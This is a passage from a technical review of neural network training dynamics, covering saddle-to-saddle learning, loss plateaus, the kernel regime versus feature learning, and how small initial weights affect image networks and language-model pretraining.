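The first relation holds because identical units receive identical gradients. In each case, a narrower network could compute the same function, and Zhang and colleagues measure the function's simplicity by how few units that network would need. A simple function therefore has low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network and few heads in an attention network.

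In this picture, a network near a saddle with h effective units begins to use one more unit during the plateau. It then stays close to a manifold with h + 1 effective units as it moves towards the next saddle. These manifolds are proved to exist for networks of any depth, but Zhang and colleagues analyse whether training stays close to them only for two-layer networks, and partly with heuristic arguments. Their simulations of deeper networks show the same pattern.

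After its first escape, a tanh network has nearly rank-one weights, but rank-one weights do not form an invariant manifold because tanh is not linear for larger inputs. Nothing then guides the network towards a second saddle, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not show saddle-to-saddle training in general. The law for r small layers still applies to their first escape.

### Plateaus due to the data or to the initial weights

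Plateaus can have two different causes. In a two-layer linear network, the weights grow exponentially along each singular direction of the correlation between inputs and targets. When the strongest direction has grown from ε to order one, the second has only reached order ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. For singular values of 3 and 2 and ε = 0.000001, that is about 0.01. All neurons grow in the same direction, and the data determine the time between drops in the loss.

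If a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, small differences between units matter more. This applies to neurons that square their input and to linear attention, which is attention without the usual softmax normalisation. In a simple model, the size v of each unit follows dv/dt = v². Two units that start at 0.001 and 0.0009 differ by about 10%, but when the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.009. The random initial weights therefore determine which unit grows first and how far the others lag behind.

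Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences in simulations with three singular values. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest initial values in a larger sample lie closer together. Adding neurons had little effect on a linear network. When the singular values were made equal, the linear network kept only its first plateau, but linear attention also kept its later ones.

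They also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks of width 1000 to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The singular value that controls the second plateau in the linear network was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for the similar digits 3 and 5. The second plateau was correspondingly longer for 3 and 5 in both kinds of network.

A network can also follow a sequence of saddles without starting from small weights. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large, low-rank weights with a small random perturbation, near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially, then went through plateaus and drops. When the initial rank was high enough for the task, the loss only fell exponentially, but the network still learned features. They conjecture that the distance to manifolds with few effective units, rather than the size of the weights, determines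 how strongly a network learns features. For random weights of equal variance, the two criteria largely agree, because large random weights are far from all such manifolds.

Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, shorten the first plateau. In four-layer linear and ReLU networks with small initial weights, bypassing one layer made training resemble that of a three-layer network, and bypassing two made it resemble that of a two-layer network. The bypassed layers can remain near zero while the others grow. These results agree with the law for r small layers if r counts only the layers the signal must pass through.

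### Later saddles and neuron pursuit

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, by Akshay Kumar and Jarvis Haupt, studies training near a saddle that comes after the one at the origin. It covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Kumar and Haupt had shown earlier that, under conditions on the activation and the initial direction, such a network leaves the origin and approaches a saddle where some neurons are active and the others have zero incoming and outgoing weights.

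Near such a saddle, the active neurons stay almost fixed. The weights of the inactive neurons remain small but turn towards directions in which their output correlates with the errors that the active neurons leave. The same happens at the origin, with the targets in place of these errors.

Later saddles can be much less flat than the origin. For example, a network with three weight matrices and neurons that square their input has an output of degree 7 in the weights, so the time scale at the origin is δ^(−5) for weights of size δ. Near the later saddle, the leading contribution of the inactive weights has degree only 3, which gives a time scale of 1/δ. For δ = 0.01, the two time scales are 10 billion and 100 time units, ignoring constants.

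The theorem requires the active weights to be at a local minimum of the smaller network's loss and places a condition on how quickly the gradient vanishes there. The activation must also be smooth enough, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. In deep linear networks, the leading contribution of the inactive weights can vanish, and higher-order terms then determine the direction of those weights.

Joining the stages requires knowing the direction of the inactive weights when training reaches the saddle. The earlier result shows that these weights are small but does not give their direction, so it cannot guarantee that they will grow. The proof for linear networks stops at the second saddle for the same reason. In experiments, Kumar and Haupt observed that training left the saddle and approached another, where an additional set of neurons was active and the rest were still close to zero.

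They based a training algorithm, neuron pursuit, on this pattern. It starts with a network that has one neuron in each hidden layer and trains it by gradient descent. It then adds a neuron, choosing its layer and initial weights, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Unlike the greedy algorithm for linear networks, which adds a neuron to every hidden layer at once, neuron pursuit can enlarge one layer at a time. The algorithm learned successfully in their experiments, but this does not prove that ordinary gradient descent activates the same neurons in the same order.

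## Image and language networks trained across many initial scales

Theorems about small initial weights mostly concern gradient flow on a fixed training set. Atanasov and colleagues looked for the same patterns in image networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They used multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine them with attention layers. All the networks used µP and divided their output by a constant D, the output divisor. Raising D acts like shrinking the initial weights.

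The divisor ranged from 10^(−5) to 10^5. For each value, Atanasov and colleagues lowered the learning rate until training converged, then tested a range of smaller learning rates. Every step used new images, except with TinyImageNet, where random rotations and crops approximated fresh data. The digits came from MNIST-1M, a million images generated by a diffusion model. Most of the other images came from CIFAR-5M, which contains about six million images resembling CIFAR-10.

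### How the best learning rate depends on the divisor

The best learning rate grew as D² when the output divisor D was small and as D^(2/L) when it was large. The D² growth follows from the stability limit 2/K, because dividing the output by D divides the NTK by D², and the NTK stays that size throughout kernel training.

With a large divisor, the weights must grow before the output can match the target, and the NTK grows with them. Atanasov and colleagues explain the second law with a chain of L single linear neurons, all with the same weight u, which starts at 1. For an input of 1, the output is (u^L − 1)/D after subtracting the initial output, so fitting a target of 1 requires u = (1 + D)^(1/L). The kernel is

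K = L·u^(2L−2)/D²,

which for large D ends at about L·D^(−2/L). The limit 2/K is then proportional to D^(2/L). For a chain of depth 4, this gives the following values.

| | D = 0.01 | D = 1 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight u at the end | 1.0025 | 1.19 | 10 |
| K at the start | 40,000 | 4 | 0.00000004 |
| K at the end | 40,600 | 11.3 | 0.04 |
| Largest stable learning rate at the end | 0.00005 | 0.18 | 50 |
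| Steps to half the target, at a tenth of this rate | 4 | 7 | 1,000 |

A single learning rate for all divisors would make some networks diverge or leave others almost untrained. At a divisor of D = 0.001, the weight updates are about 10^(−6) or smaller, close to the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers, so Atanasov and colleagues needed double precision to go lower. Divisors of 0.01 or 0.001 were already small enough to reach the kernel limit, even for vision transformers.

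When the divisor D was small, cross-entropy training at learning rates between about D² and D made the loss rise sharply before it fell again. With the squared loss, this happened only in a narrow range of learning rates near D². The difference arises because cross-entropy grows only linearly as a wrong output gets larger, so its gradient stays bounded.

### The compute limit on the divisor

Within T steps, a network with a large divisor can change its features noticeably only if the learning rate is at least about D/T. For L > 2, this lower limit rises faster with D than the upper limit D^(2/L). The two meet at

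D ≈ T^(L/(L−2)),

ignoring constants. At depth 4, ten times as many steps allow a divisor a hundred times as large. At depth 2, the wait grows only logarithmically with D and there is no such limit. When Atanasov and colleagues trained perceptrons on digits for 1,000 steps, those of depth 2 could learn at every divisor, but the usable range narrowed at depths 3 and 4. Smaller batches narrowed it further by lowering the largest usable learning rate.

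With enough training, networks with large divisors usually matched or exceeded the test accuracy of networks with D = 1, but beyond some point, increasing the divisor further improved accuracy little. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-5M, the loss fell as a steeper power of training time than in the kernel regime. If training stopped too early, an intermediate divisor looked best because the networks with the largest divisors were still on their first plateau.

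### Plateaus, alignment and similar solutions

At large divisors, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several stages. A vision transformer on TinyImageNet showed two more plateaus after its first drop. Early loss curves for different large divisors coincided when plotted against ηt/D, where t is the number of training steps. At a fixed learning rate, the number of steps before the first drop was therefore proportional to D, as it is in the chain of neurons with L > 2.

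The hidden layers changed during the plateau. Atanasov and colleagues found that the kernel formed by the last hidden layer became more aligned with the labels before the loss fell in perceptrons, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Silent alignment therefore extends to deep nonlinear networks and to images that are not whitened. But the measurement depends on how the kernel is normalised. Dividing by the sum of its singular values showed the alignment most clearly, while with other normalisations the measured alignment sometimes dipped before the loss fell.

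Networks with different large divisors ended up with similar solutions. On test images, they assigned similar outputs to the correct class, and their losses were nearly equal late in training. Past a certain point, a larger divisor therefore mainly lengthens the plateau. Kernel-regime networks also agreed closely with one another, but not with the networks that had learned features.

These plateaus depend on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so even the tiny gradients near a saddle produce full-sized steps. In a simplified version of Adam without momentum, every weight moves by exactly the learning rate η per step. A weight therefore takes about D^(1/L)/η steps to grow to D^(1/L), and this number is independent of D if η is proportional to D^(1/L). Atanasov and colleagues conclude that Adam leaves the saddle immediately and that silent alignment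 does not occur. This matters for language models, which usually train with Adam or a close relative.

### Fresh and repeated data

Earlier experiments had found that strong feature learning can hurt performance. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 clothing images split into two classes. They used the scaling of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler with an output multiplier α, which corresponds to D = 1/(α√w), and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude.

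The regimes crossed over at a value of α proportional to 1/√w, and the test errors for different widths fell on one curve when plotted against α√w. Widening a deep network at fixed D therefore keeps it at the same point between the regimes, while widening it at fixed α moves it towards the kernel regime. Geiger and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment, in which the averaged output of several networks became less accurate beyond a certain width.

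The regime with the lower test error depended on the architecture and the data. With 10,000 training images, fully connected networks did better in the kernel regime on digits, letters, clothes and photographs. When Geiger and colleagues reduced the digit images to their ten main directions of variation, feature learning did slightly better. Feature learning also did better for a convolutional network on photographs, but neither regime was clearly better for the same architecture on clothes. In later work with a convolutional network on digits, the test error fell as n^(−1/2) with feature learning and n^(−1/3) without it, where n is the number of training examples. At these rates, 100 times as much data divides the error by about 10 with feature learning and 4.6 without it.

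In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) explain why fully connected networks can perform worse when they learn features. A two-layer ReLU network that starts from small weights, or trains with slight weight decay, ends with at most about n distinct neuron directions, where n is the number of training examples. Its output has a kink wherever one of these neurons switches on. Kernel training spreads the solution over many more directions and gives a smoother function, which helps if the target is also smooth.

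They worked this out for random targets on the unit sphere in d dimensions. For sufficiently smooth targets, the expected squared test error falls as n^(−β), with

β = (2(d − 1) + 2)/(d − 1) for the NTK and β = ((d − 1) + 3)/(d − 1) for feature learning.

In five dimensions, using ten times as many examples divides the error by about 316 with the NTK but only by 56 with feature learning. For rough targets, the error falls with the same exponent for both. These results come from scaling arguments rather than a full proof, but simulations in two, three and five dimensions supported them.

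Image classes are smooth in a similar sense, because bending a picture slightly does not change what it shows. Petrini and colleagues compared how much the network's output changed under deformations that moved each pixel by about one position and under random noise of the same size. On three image sets, the kernel networks were less sensitive to the deformations, relative to the noise. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the difference in smoothness causes the difference in accuracy. Convolutional networks become less sensitive to deformations as they learn features, and the theory does not explain why.

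Several differences could reconcile these results with the benefit of large divisors on fresh data. The sweep shows that a short training run or a badly chosen learning rate can make a large divisor look harmful. But neither explains the results of Geiger and colleagues, who adapted the step size to follow gradient flow and in most experiments trained until every image was classified with a margin. Architecture alone doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because large divisors also worked for the perceptrons of Atanasov and colleagues.

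The repeated data are the more likely cause. With a fixed training set, neurons can learn directions that suit those particular examples, including their accidental features. When every step uses a new batch, a lower training loss also means a lower loss on unseen images. The comparison is still indirect, because the experiments also differed in loss function, optimiser and number of images. A direct test would train the same networks with and without repeated data, and tune the learning rate separately for every divisor.

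### Small transformers: composing rules or memorising

The initial scale can also affect what kind of solution a transformer learns. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks that combine simple operations. Smaller initial weights favoured learning the individual operations, which let the models handle new combinations, over memorising the combinations they had seen. The work comes from Zhi-Qin John Xu's group in Shanghai, which had also studied condensation in ReLU networks. In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay also affects which solution the models learn, linked learning the operations to condensation, and extended the tests to image generation and natural language.

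Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used a task from this research to examine how robust the effect is. Each of eight symbols stands for a fixed random reordering of 16 items. The model receives an item and two symbols, and must apply the two reorderings in turn. It was trained on 45 of the 64 possible symbol pairs and tested on the other 19, so it can answer the test questions if it has learned the eight reorderings but not if it has only memorised the training pairs.

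The transformer had two layers of width 64. Its initial weights had standard deviation c/√d_in, where d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. Without weight decay, accuracy on new pairs was only 13% to 17% for every c, compared with 6% for guessing among the 16 items. With suitable weight decay, accuracy reached 90% at c = 0.8. Training from smaller initial weights was less reliable. With 12 random seeds, all runs reached at least 84% at c = 1.1, but only eight exceeded 50% at c = 0.5.

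Ali concludes that when training time is limited, a moderate scale can be better than a small one, but the experiment covered a narrow range of scales. At 64 inputs, γ = 2 corresponds to c = 1/8, much smaller than 0.5. The effect also depended closely on weight decay. Applying it for only 5,000 of the 20,000 steps, in the middle of training, worked about as well as applying it throughout, while applying it only during the first 5,000 steps left accuracy at about 15%.

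### Initial scale in language-model pretraining

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*. Their exponents are for the standard deviation, so they are half the variance exponents γ used here, and they take the number of inputs to each matrix as its width. A model with 0.9 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), scored higher with γ = 2 and a weight decay of 1 than with γ = 1 and a weight decay of 0.1. After fine-tuning, it scored 21.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the smaller values and 40.2% with the larger ones. Before fine-tuning, the scores were only 1.9% and 2.4%.

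This comparison changes two settings at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the initial scale. A grid of 180-million-parameter models in the same work varies the two settings independently. The table gives the average score in per cent over eight benchmarks.

| Variance exponent γ | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
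| 1 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 1.6 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 35.2 |

With strong weight decay, the initial scale made almost no difference, possibly in part because the decay soon erases the initial weights. In the usual form of Adam with weight decay, at the peak learning rate of 0.001 used here, a decay of 1 shrinks them by a factor of about e every 1,000 steps, while a decay of 0.1 takes 10,000 steps to do the same. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 also improved the average at every scale, by more than raising γ from 1 to 2 did.

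The largest model in this work had 2.4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. At γ = 2 its loss spiked repeatedly, so Hang and colleagues chose γ = 1.16. For a matrix with 3,200 inputs, this makes the initial weights only about half as large as at γ = 1. The model scored 3.4 points higher than the standard model on average across 15 benchmarks, but this gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of very small weights.

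A year later, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reported a cleaner test, with γ as the main variable. It compared γ = 1 with γ = 2 in ordinary transformers with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens. Smaller initial weights lowered the validation loss at every size, but the gain shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest.

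They traced the shrinking gain to the normalisation layers and the attention heads. A normalisation layer divides its input by the input's typical size, computed from the mean square plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. At width 2048 and γ = 2, the mean square starts near 2.4 × 10^(−7), far below the usual constant of 10^(−5), so the layer no longer normalises properly. Lowering the constant to 10^(−12) reduced the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at γ = 2 but only by 0.001 at γ = 1. Small weights also made the model direct more attention to the first token, and adding learned gates to the attention heads reduced the loss by a further 0.047.

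With both changes, the advantage of small initial weights persisted as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%, and GSM8K from 2.7% to 7.6%. The improvement came mainly from moderately difficult tokens, while predictions of many others changed little or became slightly worse. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token showed the same pattern, up to 3.2 billion total parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

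The loss was lowest at γ = 2 and rose again for smaller weights. A transformer adds each block's output to a signal that starts as the embedding, the vector representing a token. If embeddings and weights start with standard deviation σ, the size of the blocks' total contribution relative to the embedding is of order σd = d^(1−γ/2), where d is the width. At width 2048, this is about 45 for γ = 1 and about 1 for γ = 2. For larger γ, the blocks initially contribute almost nothing.

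Calling γ = 2 the saddle-to-saddle regime would be misleading here because normalisation restores the input of each block to order one, skip connections carry the signal past the small matrices, and Adam greatly shortens the time spent near a saddle. The 2026 experiments list one peak learning rate for each model size, but the best rate can depend on the initial scale, so tuning it separately for each scale might change the size of the advantage.

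The evidence for small initial weights on their own extends only to ordinary transformers with 1.5 billion parameters and sparsely activated ones with 3.2 billion. The trillion-token run also changed the weight decay, so it does not isolate the effect of small weights. These experiments show that the initial scale can improve a language model, but they did not measure the model's NTK or how its loss plateaus depend on width, so they do not establish which regime larger models train in.

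### Measuring the regime of a network

The most direct measurement is the relative change of the NTK. One computes the matrix of kernel values on a set of test inputs before and after training, and divides the size of the difference by the size of the initial matrix. Geiger and colleagues found that this ratio was proportional to D in the kernel regime, reached order one at the crossover, and grew roughly as D^1.3 for large divisors. In the chain of single neurons, training multiplies the kernel by (1 + D)^(2−2/L), which for depth 4 gives an exponent of 1.5 at large D. (Their own scaling argument also gives 1.5 for three hidden layers, although they print 1.66.)

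Repeating the measurement at several widths shows which limit a network approaches, because the ratio shrinks with width only in the kernel regime and grows with width only in the saddle-to-saddle regime. A large change in the kernel does not show that the network has learned useful features, since the kernel may only have increased in magnitude. To test for useful features, Geiger and colleagues trained a new model with the final NTK held fixed, and it classified test images about as well as the network itself.

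The length of the first plateau is an easier test, because it grows with width only in the saddle-to-saddle regime. The comparison requires learning rates scaled in the same way. It also requires ordinary gradient descent, because Adam can remove the plateau even if the initial weights stay the same. A plateau may also come from a target that is hard to detect, and changing the output divisor D helps to distinguish this cause from small weights. For a deep network already in the large-D range, doubling D at a fixed learning rate should double the length of a plateau caused by small weights.

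Weight rank is easier to measure in a large model, but harder to interpret. The 2026 language-model experiments used the stable rank, which Tu and colleagues also applied to learned matrices. Ali used the participation ratio, the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, the stable rank is 2.0 but the participation ratio is 60, so results that use different measures are not comparable. Even within Ali's experiments, the participation ratio did not rise or fall steadily with accuracy.

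A high rank does not rule out feature learning, because a µP network can store what it has learned in a few outlying singular values. A low rank can come from weight decay instead of small initial weights. Tracking the rank throughout training is more informative than measuring only its final value. In the 2026 language models of Hang and colleagues, the stable rank at γ = 2 fell steeply and then climbed, so a measurement taken only at the end would have missed the fall. At γ = 1, the stable rank started high and declined slowly.
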